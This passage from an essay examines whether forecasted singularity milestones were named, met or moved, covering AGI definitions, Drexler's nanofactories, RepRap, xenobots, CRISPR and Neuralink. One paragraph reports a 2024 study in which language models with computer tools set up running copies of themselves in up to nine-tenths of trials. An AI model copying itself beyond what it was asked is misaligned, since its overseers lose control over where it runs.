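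Suppose a believer predicts a general machine and then presents a program that wins at Go. A sceptic replies that the program is not general, and the believer complains that the goalposts have moved. If the sceptic never agreed to accept a win at Go as the test, the believer has replaced the criterion. Rao is right that this happens, and checking what the sceptic originally asked for is the way to detect it.

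Rao's aeroplane comparison now looks weak. Seventeen months after he made it, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Toner considers clearly general in a way no earlier AI was, though below human level in most respects. Rao also denies that humans are general intelligences, so it is hard to see what achievement could change his mind.

*AGI is Here*, an essay by a believer, openly makes the kind of shift that Rao describes. It admits that current models are not "AGI the way we expected it", since people often use the term for systems that also keep learning and have robot bodies. The essay instead calls them "minimum viable AGI", which lowers the bar but lets readers see by how much.

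### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, reject the search for a better criterion. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a good milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects on the world were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither an unmistakable arrival nor immediate effects, because businesses, workers and laws take decades to adapt to a new technology.

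Narayanan and Kapoor also find a flaw in each kind of definition of AGI. Some definitions concern what happens inside the machine, which is hard to observe, and machines keep passing the behavioural tests used as a substitute. Others rely on benchmark scores, which encourage developers to build systems that do well on the benchmark but may not be useful for anything else. A third kind concerns effects on the world, such as OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether AI outperforms medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people, so no laboratory test of the AI can settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

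They add that "humans are a moving target". When AI takes over a task, the task becomes cheaper and people move to other work. Suppose AI outperforms people at 60 of the 100 most valuable kinds of work. Some years later, those 60 may account for only a small share of the economy's value, and "most economically valuable work" may again mean work that people do better. The milestone would then have moved even though its wording stayed the same. Fixing the list of tasks in advance, as of a given year, would prevent this.

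The best reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the faster forecast in the joint essay. The group agrees that progress will be continuous, but argues that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest. It also argues that a vague concept can have clear cases. People could dispute whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a human, but a jumbo jet certainly is. The group adds that slow adoption elsewhere matters less if AI laboratories, which face little regulation and are skilled at using AI, immediately use each new model to speed up their own research.

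This reply shows that the lack of a sharp threshold does not rule out sudden consequences. It does not make AGI a clear milestone, however, because rapid change need not have a definite starting point. AI could transform the world within a few years even if people could never agree on the day AGI arrived.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI which improves itself without limit could prove them wrong, but point out that definitions of AGI do not test for this ability. In the joint essay, they agreed that their view would have failed, or stopped being useful, if "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything top humans can do but faster and more cheaply, were in use within a decade. Narayanan kept his criterion in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), which retains the exception for self-improvement and again denies that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of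 work.

However, both groups had also predicted in the joint essay that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By October 2026, Clark was describing AI that worked at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. Because the prediction had a date, it is clear that both groups underestimated AI.

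## Case histories: atomic manufacturing and self-replicating products

People have attached more dates and budgets to atomic manufacturing than to most stages on the way to the singularity, so it is a good case for the three-part test of whether a criterion was named in advance, met, and then replaced with a harder one.

### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually make things by mixing substances in a liquid or gas and letting the molecules collide at random. They can choose the temperature, proportions and catalyst to make some reactions more likely, but they can't choose which molecules collide. This works well for aspirin, where every molecule is the same, but poorly for an object in which each of a million atoms has its own place, because similar spots on the object are equally likely to react.

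Drexler proposed controlling the position of the molecules instead. A programmed machine would carry a reactive molecule to one chosen spot and hold it there until a bond formed. Other spots would stay unchanged because nothing reactive would come near them. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a tool that approaches the workpiece, adds or removes one or more atoms, withdraws and reloads, repeating the cycle until every atom is in the right place. Researchers call this mechanosynthesis because mechanical force causes the reaction.

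A single tool that placed a million atoms per second would need 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. A million such tools would need 1,600 years, but a trillion would need 14 hours.

In 1986 Drexler expected assemblers to reach such numbers by copying themselves, but he soon dropped that part of the idea. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) writes that further study showed self-replication to be needlessly complex, and that "there is simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines". His 1992 book *Nanosystems* instead described desktop factories, with the tools fixed in place like machines on an assembly line. By 2006 he expected a factory weighing 10 kilograms to make 10 kilograms of atomically precise products in a few hours or less, with raw materials as the main cost. This criterion is unusually clear, because anyone could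 check it with scales, a clock and a good microscope.

### Dates and budgets

In 2005 Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, according to *The slow road to digital matter*, an essay on the physicist Richard Jones's blog, Soft Machines. That same year, the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies carried a text by staff of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the technology's risks. They disclaimed any expertise in AI but felt "safe in stating" that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years. They were commenting on a forecast by the AI researcher Doug Lenat, who expected the singularity itself in less than ten years.

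Unlike forecasters who gave a date, Robert Freitas, who started the Nanofactory Collaboration with Ralph Merkle in 2000, gave a budget. In an interview with the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, he estimated that an ideal programme would cost $1–5 million a year for five years, $20–50 million a year for the next six, and about $100 million a year after that. It would produce a simple desktop nanofactory in year 16, at a total cost of about $900 million. The key early milestone was placing carbon at chosen positions on a diamond surface by the end of year five. Freitas warned that a badly focused project could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much.

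This schedule depended on funding that mostly never came, so it can't be said to have run late. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its members' time and equipment at $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. That comes to $3.8 million over ten years, whereas Freitas had estimated that the first, most primitive phase alone would take about $5 million over five years. Much of the later money paid for experiments at the University of Nottingham, where Philip Moriarty's group found diamond surfaces so hard to image that it switched to silicon after about ten months.

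Freitas's plan therefore neither succeeded nor failed as written, but the calendar forecasts expired in 2015 and 2025. In the mid-2000s, the philanthropist Ted Waitt complained in a statement on Foresight Institute's *roadmap background* that the promise of nanotechnology had stayed "twenty years away for the past twenty years".

### What exists in late 2026

*Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) says the nanofactory "remains a long-term goal" forty years after Drexler's book. But researchers can now do several things that resemble parts of it.

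Researchers have moved single atoms since about 1990 with the scanning tunnelling microscope, which passes a tiny electric current between a sharp tip and a surface. In September, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) described an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can manipulate individual molecules to build materials. The chemist Ned Seeman founded DNA nanotechnology, in which researchers design DNA strands that fold and link into planned shapes. By 2006, according to Drexler, they could design and make a three-dimensional structure of a million atoms in a single working day. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular motors. The Covid-19 vaccines from Moderna and BioNTech rely on lipid nanoparticles, fatty capsules that carry genetic instructions into cells.

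These are successes, but none is a smaller version of Drexler's factory. The microscope works on one spot at a time. DNA strands and lipids assemble in water without a machine to position them, and the DNA method works only for a narrow range of materials.

### Carbon atoms in chosen places

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing, has come closest to what Drexler had in mind. Freitas and Merkle have co-authored papers from the company.

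The tip of an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope is a poor chemical tool because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged, and the arrangement can change during an experiment. The company's researchers in effect inverted the microscope. They move a chip with a flat silicon face, and tall molecules standing on the opposite surface serve as the sharp points. Each molecule can image the chip and react with it.

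In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used molecules with three legs, a rigid cage and, on top, a pair of carbon atoms capped by iodine. They worked at 4 kelvin (−269 °C).

1. They knocked two hydrogen atoms off the chip's hydrogen-coated face, which exposed two reactive silicon atoms.
2. They stripped the iodine from one of the molecules, which made its carbon pair reactive too.
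3. They lined up the carbon pair with the two silicon atoms and turned off the voltage, so that only mechanical force would drive the reaction.
4. They brought the surfaces together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair, and checked for a change after each step.
5. Once a bond had formed, they pulled back. The carbon pair usually broke away from its molecule and stayed on the silicon.

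This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The researchers placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also added a pair to one already on the chip, forming a chain of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported before.

Building two of these chains side by side took four steps in a row, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent. Multiplying the rates gives about a 70 per cent chance that all four steps work. The medical robots that Freitas has designed contain billions of atoms, but at 93 per cent per step, even a run of 100 placements would be free of errors only about once in a thousand tries.

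Better tools can make these steps more reliable. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same molecule on bare silicon, where it left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often tore out a silicon atom instead. They then designed a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which binds more tightly, and shortened the molecule's legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 attempts at 77 kelvin. Even with no failures in 163 attempts, the true failure rate could be nearly 2 per cent. But the researchers also showed that they could correct some errors. When a step left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they saw it in the next image and removed it.

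The experiments bear on a 2003 argument between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist and Nobel laureate who said such machines were impossible. Smalley argued that a tool would need too many "fat fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that its "sticky fingers" would not let go of the atom they carried. Drexler answered that the tool would only have to position a reactive group, and the geometry would determine the rest. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay in a cryonics newsletter whose readers have reason to hope for molecular repair, argues that the experiments largely vindicate Drexler. It is right on this narrow point. On the hydrogen-coated chip, the tool left its carbon where the researchers wanted it in 84 to 97 per cent of attempts, depending on the step. On bare silicon it often kept the carbon and pulled out a silicon atom, and the redesigned molecule did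 so in every attempt, so a tool's grip depends at least partly on its design. *Mechanosynthesis* also states that the company has not built an assembler.

The researchers have also not quite met the milestone that Freitas set for year five, since they placed carbon on silicon and he had asked for diamond. Counting it as met would lower the standard slightly, but the people involved have not raised it. Damian Allis, a co-author who had worked on the theory for more than 22 years, said on social media that it was "beyond gratifying" to report experimental advances at last, according to Future Timeline (2026).

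### Why it took so long

Jones, writing on Soft Machines, considers a political explanation for the slow progress, a practical one and a conceptual one.

The political explanation is popular with Drexler's supporters. According to Drexler, popular culture turned his assemblers into swarms of "nanobots" that would eat the world. He says scientists who made coatings and particles did not want the public to associate them with nanobots, so they dismissed the whole idea as nonsense, and molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States. Jones agrees that the debates were bad-tempered but doubts that they explain much. He points out that young scientists can build a career on proving a Nobel laureate wrong, and that American taboos did not bind anyone in China.

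The practical explanation is that the early proponents underestimated how hard the work would be. Jones listed six technical obstacles in 2005 and sees little progress on them since. When he made a similar case in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Freitas and Merkle replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008) that several of his points were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Freitas also acknowledged the difficulties in his Lifeboat interview, saying that a surprising number of plausible reactions don't work when examined closely and that he expected the universe to remain "equally recalcitrant" at every later stage.

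Jones's deeper explanation is that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. Drexler took living cells as proof that molecular machinery is possible, but designed his machines like miniature factories with gears and bearings. Inside a warm, wet cell, molecules constantly knock everything about, surfaces cling to each other and water feels as thick as syrup. Cells make use of these conditions, with parts that assemble themselves and work by changing shape. In Jones's view, the makers of molecular motors and DNA structures drew better lessons from biology and got results.

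The Ottawa experiments weaken the practical explanation somewhat, since they show that a funded team can make progress, but they hardly affect the conceptual one. The researchers worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, with no water and very little random motion, so they avoided the conditions that Jones thinks would stop Drexler's machines from working. Biostasis replies that a product need not work in the conditions where it is made, since factories use vacuum chambers to make computer chips that run on a desk. This is a good answer for a computer but a less convincing one for a robot with moving parts in the bloodstream, which is the application Kurzweil needs.

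The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company helped fund the work. This is equally consistent with Drexler's complaint that the idea had lacked support and with Jones's reply that people outside the United States were free to pursue it.

Jones also asks whether the delay postpones the singularity. Kurzweil had expected molecular nanotechnology a few years before superhuman AI, which he put in 2029. According to Jones, Silicon Valley enthusiasts now expect artificial general intelligence to arrive anyway and then develop the nanotechnology. This turns nanotechnology from a step towards the singularity into a result of it. Nobody has changed the criterion for atomic manufacturing, but its late arrival no longer counts against the larger forecast. Jones doubts that AI will help much if the problem is the design rather than the politics.

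### How the word "nanotechnology" widened

In the late 1980s, the word "nanotechnology" suggested Drexler's assemblers. Many scientists were already working on very small things, such as thin coatings, fine particles and large molecules, and Drexler recalls that interest in their work multiplied once they called it nanotechnology. The growth that followed came partly from new research and partly from "relabeling". In 2001 the United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative, a programme worth billions of dollars. Drexler says its organisers excluded molecular manufacturing entirely.

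The change also affected a law. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, report that in 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of safety issues, including self-replicating machines and the distribution of molecular manufacturing. The final law required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. The legal scholar Glenn Reynolds complained that this was like studying the feasibility of computer chips, since scientists had already demonstrated self-assembly. The resulting review, which the National Research Council published in 2006, also considered more ambitious manufacturing. It found no experiments that would allow reliable predictions of error rates or speeds, and recommended conducting some.

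The word "nanotechnology" now covers much more than the original idea of atomically precise manufacturing. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* notes that carbon nanotubes, DNA structures and scanning tunnelling microscopes all count as nanotechnology. None of them is atomically precise manufacturing, because nobody can use them to make large objects under program control. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* finds that nanoscale work has spread to more disciplines than people imagined twenty years ago.

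The broader term makes it easy to count lesser achievements towards the milestone. In a 2006 endorsement of Drexler's book, Kurzweil wrote that people were "starting to apply precise molecular assembly" in cell-sized devices that target cancer and in better solar panels. Neither involved a machine that put molecules in place. Kurzweil expected the stage to be fully realised in a couple of decades, but his examples made it look as though it had already begun.

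Different people have used the word "nanotechnology" for different things. The makers of coatings never promised an assembler, and Drexler never accepted their coatings as one. He kept asking for large, atomically precise products at low cost. Someone who hears that nanotechnology is already a large industry could therefore easily make the mistake of concluding that the stage arrived, nobody was impressed, and the singularity's proponents moved on to something else.

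Atomic manufacturing therefore passes only the first part of the test. Its backers named the milestone in advance, and some gave a criterion for checking it. Engineers have not reached the milestone, so nobody has had the chance to replace it with a harder one. Some of the predicted dates have passed, and looser use of the term has hidden how much remains to be done.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

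The idea of self-replicating products predates Drexler's assembler. In lectures beginning in 1948, von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. This seems impossible at first, for two reasons. A machine that builds from a plan must contain both the plan and the means to carry it out, so one would expect it to be more complicated than its product. And if the plan has to describe the whole machine, it must include a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on forever.

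Von Neumann avoided this by using the plan in two ways. His machine has a constructor, which can build whatever a plan describes, a copier, which duplicates a plan without interpreting it, and a controller that operates both. The plan describes these three devices but not itself. To reproduce, the controller runs the constructor to build the three devices, runs the copier to duplicate the plan, and puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then reproduce in the same way. Cells use DNA in much the same way, both reading it and copying it, although von Neumann worked out the logic before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

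In his first version, the machine drifted among loose parts and picked out the ones it needed. This makes the logic clear but skips the problem of making the parts, which any real product would face.

In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Freeman Dyson expected people to learn "in the next century" to build an "egg machine" whose descendants would grow into an industrial complex of any size, able to build cities or raise chickens. He thought it would permanently end purely economic difficulties, but added that "we shall find no lack of fresh problems to take their place". People who complain about moving milestones make a similar observation, though Dyson was cheerful about it.

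### Counting the parts

Engineers use the word closure for the share of a machine's parts that it can make itself. The figure depends heavily on what they count.

Suppose a machine has 100 parts. It makes 50 of them, and its owner buys the rest: 40 fasteners, such as nuts and bolts, and 10 electronic parts. Closure is 50 out of 100, or 50 per cent. If the designer leaves fasteners out of the count, arguing that they are cheap and available everywhere, closure rises to 50 out of 60, or 83 per cent, although the machine has not changed.

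The designer could also split ten of the home-made parts into two pieces each. The machine would then make 60 of its 110 parts, and closure would rise to 55 per cent, though the machine could do nothing new. Replacing the 40 bolts with joints that snap together would be a real improvement, because the owner would have less to buy.

Even with high closure, the supply of bought parts limits growth. Going from one machine to 1,024 takes ten doublings, and the 1,023 new machines need ten electronic parts each, or 10,230 in all. If the shops sell only 1,000 of these parts a year, the owners can add at most 100 machines a year, however fast each machine works. Growth stops being exponential and follows the supply of the scarcest part. Dyson's industrial complex of any size would need 100 per cent closure, or a supply of bought parts that grew as fast as the number of machines.

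Engineers sometimes call the bought parts "vitamins" because the machine needs them but cannot make them. Some engineers want a machine to depend on such parts. Freitas and Merkle recommend designs that need an ingredient not found in nature, so that an escaped machine could not multiply. They also helped write guidelines, published through the Foresight Institute in 2000, under which artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment. A responsible designer would therefore deliberately stop short of complete closure.

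### RepRap

RepRap, which the engineer Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, is the best-known attempt at a self-replicating product for the home. The project's machine is a 3D printer that builds objects from thin layers of melted plastic, and many of its own parts are plastic. In 2008 the team assembled a second printer from plastic parts that the first had made, and the new machine soon began printing parts for a third.

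The team counted roughly half of the printer's parts as self-made, excluding nuts and bolts. Owners had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble everything by hand. In *RepRap: the replicating rapid prototyper* (2011), Bowyer and his colleagues described this as replication with human assistance and compared the printer to a flower that relies on insects. The owner gets useful plastic objects in return for assembling the next printer, much as an insect gets nectar for carrying pollen.

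They estimated that people had built about 4,500 machines in two and a half years. Starting from one, that is about 12 doublings, or one every two and a half months. Not all of these machines were made using other printers, since people also cut or moulded some of the parts. Today most buyers get 3D printers made in ordinary factories, which can make them more cheaply than other printers can.

RepRap met its makers' own criterion for success but was barely a start toward meeting Dyson's, because a printer that cannot make a motor or tighten a screw will not grow into a city. Dyson set that criterion in 1972, so a critic who still applies it has not moved the milestone.

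### Xenobots and later machines

The xenobot is a clump of living cells from the embryo of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The cells grow tiny hairs that beat and push the clump through water. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues put such clumps into a dish with tens of thousands of loose frog cells. As the clumps swam, they swept the loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 or so cells stuck together, grew hairs over about five days, and began to swim. Some of these offspring then swept up new piles.

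The researchers required a parent to produce a working copy by moving material outside its own body, which they had not seen any other organism do. Each generation tended to be smaller than the last, so the process soon died out. Round clumps produced two generations at most. The team then used a computer to search for better shapes, and it found a C shape that gathered cells more effectively. Parents of this shape reached four generations, though their offspring were round.

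RepRap and the xenobots each address a different part of von Neumann's problem. The RepRap printer makes many of its own parts but cannot assemble them, while the xenobots assemble their offspring from living cells supplied by the researchers. Those cells already contained a full set of genetic instructions and would stick together unaided. Calling both systems "self-replicating" is defensible only if one specifies that the printer makes parts and the xenobots assemble them.

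More recent research has mostly focused on assembly. Abdel-Rahman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2022) described small robots that join standard blocks into larger structures and could, in principle, join them into more robots. Wyder and colleagues (2025), in *Robot metabolism*, built bar-shaped modules that crawl together and connect into larger bodies using magnets at their ends. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar, used it as a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. These robots can grow and repair themselves, but people made every bar, motor and battery.

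Software is much easier to replicate than a machine, because copying a file requires no physical parts. Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, asked two language models, each with tools for operating a computer, to set up a separate running copy of themselves. One succeeded in half of its trials and the other in nine-tenths. This matters for safety, but anyone whose milestone was machines that make machines, and who now cites copied software, has changed the criterion. The copy also runs on chips that the software cannot make, so these are vitamins too.

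### Has this milestone moved?

Living things complicate the answer, because people have used self-replicating products for thousands of years. Freitas and Merkle mention horses and the microbes that make beer, and they cite a charity that gives farm animals to poor families as an example of distributing a safe self-replicating technology. If the criterion is loose enough to include living things, this stage was complete before writing was invented. But people who treated self-replicating products as a sign of the singularity did not mean farm animals or microbes.

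Dyson and Drexler meant a machine that builds more machines from raw materials with little help. Both named it in advance, so the stage passes the first part of the test. It fails the second because none of the machines described here comes close to making and assembling all its own parts. Dyson's deadline is still decades away, whether he meant a hundred years or the twenty-first century.

Drexler is the only person in this section who clearly changed his requirements, and he relaxed them. By 1992 he no longer wanted assemblers that copied themselves, because a desktop factory would do the same job more simply. He explained the change in print, and he did not make it in response to any success. Replication remained part of the plan, though. Freitas told Lifeboat that the first products of a nanofactory would almost certainly be more nanofactories.

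## Case histories: genome editing and joining humans with computers

Nobody has built Drexler's nanofactory or Dyson's egg machine, but doctors already treat patients by editing their genes. Genome editing therefore gives us a better chance to see what people do with a milestone once it has been reached.

### What Kurzweil and Vinge expected from biology

Kurzweil predicted that three overlapping revolutions in the first half of this century, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, would start the singularity. By robotics he mainly meant AI that exceeds human intelligence. In 2005 he thought the genetics revolution had just started and would peak in the 2010s. He expected it to bring "the virtual elimination of disease" and much longer lives.

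Researchers had been trying gene therapy on people since 1990, often by replacing a virus's own genes with a new one. They had little control over where the new DNA went in a cell's genome, which Kurzweil named as a major hurdle. He thought changing the genes of adults held the real promise, and wrote of "designer baby boomers" as well as designer babies.

Kurzweil did not treat any of this as the threshold. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's remark that people with finely tuned DNA would still be "second-class robots", and he expected designer babies to matter little this century. He thought the technology was ten to twenty years away and the children would need another twenty to grow up, by which time machine intelligence would be overtaking anything genes could do.

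Vinge gave biology a larger role, since it was the only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence that he did not tie to better computer hardware. But curing a blood disease does not make anyone superhumanly intelligent. Even the article that called CRISPR a sign of the singularity did not present it as the singularity's arrival.

### How CRISPR and base editing work

CRISPR began as a bacterial defence against viruses. The editing tool has two parts, a protein called Cas9 that cuts DNA and a strand of RNA that guides Cas9 to the right place.

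1. Researchers make a guide with about 20 letters that match the stretch of DNA they want to change.
2. Inside the cell, Cas9 binds briefly wherever it meets a certain short sequence. If the neighbouring DNA pairs with the guide, Cas9 stays.
3. Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA.
4. The cell repairs the break. Usually it joins the two ends and often adds or loses a few letters, which can disable the gene. If researchers supply a template, the cell sometimes copies that into the gap instead.

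A sequence of 20 letters has about 1.1 trillion (4^20) possible forms, so an exact match elsewhere among the genome's three billion letters is unlikely to arise by chance. But Cas9 sometimes cuts where a few letters differ, which is a safety concern.

Researchers can aim the cut well but have less control over the repair, so the method is better at switching genes off than at correcting them. In 2016 David Liu's laboratory at Harvard introduced base editing, which uses a partly disabled Cas9 attached to an enzyme to change a single letter chemically without cutting both strands. One version changes C into a letter that the cell reads as T, and another, from 2017, changes A into a letter that the cell reads as G. The cell then changes the opposite strand to match.

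### From the test tube to the liver

People have been able to say "we can edit the genome" since 2012, but have meant different things by it. That year, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed in a test tube that they could direct Cas9 to cut a DNA sequence of their choice. In early 2013, other groups did the same in human cells in a dish.

In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from the virus, and his data suggested that the girls' cells did not all carry the same changes. Scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison.

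Britain approved the first CRISPR therapy, Casgevy, in November 2023, and the United States followed in December. Casgevy treats sickle-cell disease, in which faulty haemoglobin deforms red blood cells. Doctors remove blood-forming stem cells, and technicians cut a genetic switch that normally turns off the fetal form of haemoglobin. After chemotherapy clears the patient's bone marrow, doctors return the edited cells, which make fetal haemoglobin again.

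In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated an infant, KJ Muldoon, whose rare liver disorder let ammonia build up in his blood. The team designed a base editor for his particular mutation in about six months and delivered it to his liver in fatty capsules. He could then eat more protein and needed less medication. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy*, a collection of trade reports, includes an article on how a bespoke CRISPR treatment could be a blueprint for diseases with a single patient. American regulators have begun to adapt. *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) describes an approval framework for therapies that help different groups of patients with the same disease.

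By late 2026 lonvo-z, Intellia's drug that edits genes inside the body, was close to approval. It switches off a liver gene in people with hereditary angioedema, a disease that causes sudden and sometimes fatal swelling. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The First CRISPR Drug That Edits You From the Inside Is Almost* (2026), one infusion cut attacks by 87 per cent in a late-stage trial, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must decide by 10 March 2027. The edit cannot be reversed, and technicians cannot check the edited cells before they are in the patient's body, as they can with Casgevy.

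Base editing has also advanced. The Biotech Times' *Beam Therapeutics' risto-cel hits BEACON primary endpoint in sickle cell* (2026) reports that a base-edited treatment for sickle-cell disease met all the main goals of its trial. The Biotech Times' *Beam Therapeutics reports base editing proof of concept in GSDIa trial* (2026) describes two patients with a disease that disrupts blood sugar who, after a single dose, could fast for 15 hours and stopped taking starch supplements.

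Editing may eventually reach people with common conditions too. In an early trial, one infusion of another CRISPR drug, CTX310, had lowered LDL cholesterol by 53 per cent after a year, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics' CTX310 shows durable lipid cuts at one year* (2026). This is close to what Kurzweil wanted in 2005, when he wrote about changing adults' genes and listed new ways to fight heart disease.

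### Patients, embryos and complex traits

All of these treatments edit some of a patient's cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the changes. Edits to an embryo, however, can reach every cell, including the eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations. At the end of 2015 the US Congress barred the FDA from considering trials of embryo editing.

Kurzweil forecast that the technology for designer babies would arrive between 2015 and 2025, and He Jiankui's experiment falls within that period. The forecast came true if a designer baby is any child whose genes someone deliberately changed. But the character who raises the subject in Kurzweil's book worries about parents making their children "perfect". He Jiankui tried to disable one gene and did it badly, so counting his experiment as fulfilling the forecast would lower the standard.

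Redesigning a complex trait is much harder, because thousands of places in the genome each have a tiny effect. Geneticists have found about 12,000 places that influence height. To see what this means for editing, suppose that 10,000 places influence a test score, that each comes in two equally common versions, and that the effects simply add up. Suppose also that scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and that genes account for half of the variance, or 112.5. Everyone has two copies of each place, so there are 20,000 copies in all. If one version is worth *a* points more than the other, each copy contributes *a*²/4 to the variance, so

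20,000 × *a*²/4 = 112.5, which gives *a* = 0.15.

A gain of 15 points would then take 100 changes in one embryo. If each change worked 99 per cent of the time, all 100 would work in 37 per cent of embryos. This calculation assumes that geneticists know which letters to change, but their studies usually identify only a stretch of DNA that contains the cause. A change that improves one trait may also harm another. Even if everything went well, the child would be bright but not superhuman, and so would not meet Vinge's criterion.

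The claim "we can edit the genome" is therefore true of patients' cells, true of embryos only in a crude sense, and false of complex traits. Anyone who confuses editing patients' cells with editing complex traits will think a far greater milestone has passed than actually has.

### What happened to the genetics milestone

Genome editing meets part of the three-part test. Kurzweil named the genetics revolution in advance, and researchers can now change an adult's genes at a chosen place, which was one of his goals. They are still far from eliminating disease. Kurzweil did not respond to CRISPR by demanding something harder, since he had already ranked genetics below nanotechnology and AI in 2005.

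Kurzweil did postpone the date, though. The peak he had expected in the 2010s did not come. In a 2018 interview that appears in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, he called clinical applications "a trickle today" and predicted a flood over the next decade. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expected biotechnology to cure diseases and extend healthy lives during "the coming decade". He never said how to recognise the peak, so nobody can measure exactly how far he has postponed it.

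Gene editing is starting to look ordinary in the drug industry. The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026) treats the first approved CRISPR therapy as a line in a company's results, with sales nearly six times those of a year earlier. But at the American list price of $2.2 million, $99 million would pay for only 45 treatments. The novelty has worn off long before most people who could benefit have been treated. This fits the claim that stages arrive in pieces and people adjust to each piece, but it does not show that anyone expected those pieces to be the singularity.

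### What joining with computers was supposed to mean

Merging with computers has a much stronger claim to be a singularity milestone, but only if it makes the user more intelligent. In 1993 Vinge wrote that links between people and computers might become so intimate that users could "reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), an outline from his website, still lists the amplification of human intelligence as a possible path to the singularity and calls it the "radical endpoint" of research on human-computer interfaces.

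Kurzweil's version was more detailed. In 2005 he predicted that in the 2020s people would begin to augment their brains with nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the bloodstream. The nanobots would first handle routine work such as sensory processing and memory, then skills and logical analysis. Around 2030 they would add fast connections between brain cells and link brains directly to machine intelligence. During the 2030s the artificial part of people's thinking would become dominant. Kurzweil preferred nanobots to surgical implants because an implant reaches a few places in the brain at most, while nanobots could occupy billions.

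This stage therefore depends on atomic manufacturing or something like it. If nobody can build the nanobots, the merger has to wait or happen another way. Surgical implants are the main alternative so far.

### How an implant reads the brain

On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded. As Vance describes in *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up electrical signals from nearby neurons, and a device about the size of a coin sends the data wirelessly to a computer.

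The injury that paralysed Arbaugh stopped signals from reaching his limbs, but neurons in the motor cortex still fire when a paralysed person tries to move. To calibrate such a system, the person watches a cursor and imagines moving it while the computer records which neurons fire. Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 30 times when the person tries to move right, and 10 times when they try to move left. The computer can then estimate the intended speed to the right as

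speed = (firing rate − 20)/10,

which gives 1 for right, −1 for left and 0 for rest. A single neuron fires too irregularly to steer by, but random variations partly cancel out across many neurons. With 100 similar neurons that vary independently, the typical error falls to a tenth.

Speech implants work in a similar way, except that the electrodes record from areas that control the lips, tongue and throat. Many times a second, the computer estimates the probability that the person is trying to make each sound of the language. A language model then chooses the most probable sequence of words. This removes many errors, but the model sometimes supplies a word because it is common in English, even if the neural signal better matched a different one.

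### How well the implants perform

Researchers often test cursor control by asking people to click on one square in a grid. If the grid has *N* squares, and the person makes *C* correct and *I* incorrect selections in *t* seconds, the bit rate is

log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *I*)/*t*.

In 2024 Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second. On a grid of 900 squares, that would mean about 49 more correct selections than wrong ones each minute. Neuralink's engineers reached about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse. The implant restored most of an ability Arbaugh had lost, but it did not make him faster than an uninjured person.

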